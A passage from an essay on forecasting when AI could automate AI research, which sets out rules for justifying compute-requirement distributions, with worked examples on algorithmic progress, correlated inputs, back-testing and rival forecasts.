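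*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* finds the same pattern for the length of tasks AI can complete. In its model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of task length. With a slowdown based on OpenAI's spending forecasts, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The delays are longer for harder milestones.

That model assumes AI can't set off rapid progress through better software alone. Kwa's model allows AI to help with research, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research is still 2032, although compute growth falls to 2x a year by 2030 and keeps declining. His result suggests that the delays in the table are too long, at least for AI research. But his model never reaches 100% automation, and the last few tasks matter most if the requirement is high.

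### Rules for justifying a distribution

A forecast of required compute should state which year's algorithms it assumes, which tasks are to be automated, and whether the requirement allows for extra thinking time. If algorithms improve 3x a year, 1e32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms is the same requirement as 1.2e30 FLOP with 2026 algorithms, so two forecasters who agree could appear to differ by nearly two orders of magnitude. Forecasters could also hide a real disagreement by quoting the same figure when one means automating AI research and the other means automating every cognitive task.

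Forecasters should publish the whole distribution, because a median can hide a lot. Until January 2024, the published dates from Epoch AI's Direct Approach model were conditional on transformative AI arriving this century, so they left out the chance that it wouldn't. Epoch AI's page now gives a 91% probability that it will arrive by 2100. In August 2023, Epoch AI also fixed a bug that had produced extremely low compute requirements in a small percentage of simulations. An error like that barely moves the median but can greatly change the probability of an early date.

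Inputs that depend on the same fact should vary together. For example, the rate of algorithmic progress affects both today's effective compute and its future growth. Suppose the best models used 3e26 physical FLOP, physical compute grows 4x a year, and full automation would require 2e32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Full automation is then 5.6 years away if algorithms have improved 1.8x a year since 2022 and keep doing so, and 2.2 years away if the rate is 5.3x. A simulation that draws today's effective compute and its growth rate separately will often combine a high starting point with slow growth, or a low one with fast growth. Both combinations give about 3.5 years, so the simulated range of dates is too narrow.

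Back-testing, which Davidson's reviewer proposed for the FTM, is harder. Kwa thinks a back-test of his model probably isn't feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. Forecasters can still test the parts separately. The assumptions about growth are old enough to check, and the ones about algorithms were badly wrong. To test the link between compute and automation, forecasters can record predictions now, such as the share of research automated at 1e29 and 1e30 FLOP, and compare them with measurements later.

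Forecasters should report their results under rival distributions as well as their own. With growth of 10x a year and no help from AI, the low forecaster gives a 59% chance of full automation by the end of 2030 and the high forecaster gives 18%. Someone who trusted both equally before the cut at 2e28 would now give 37%. That average is a reasonable summary of one person's beliefs, but on its own it doesn't show that most of the uncertainty comes from a single input.
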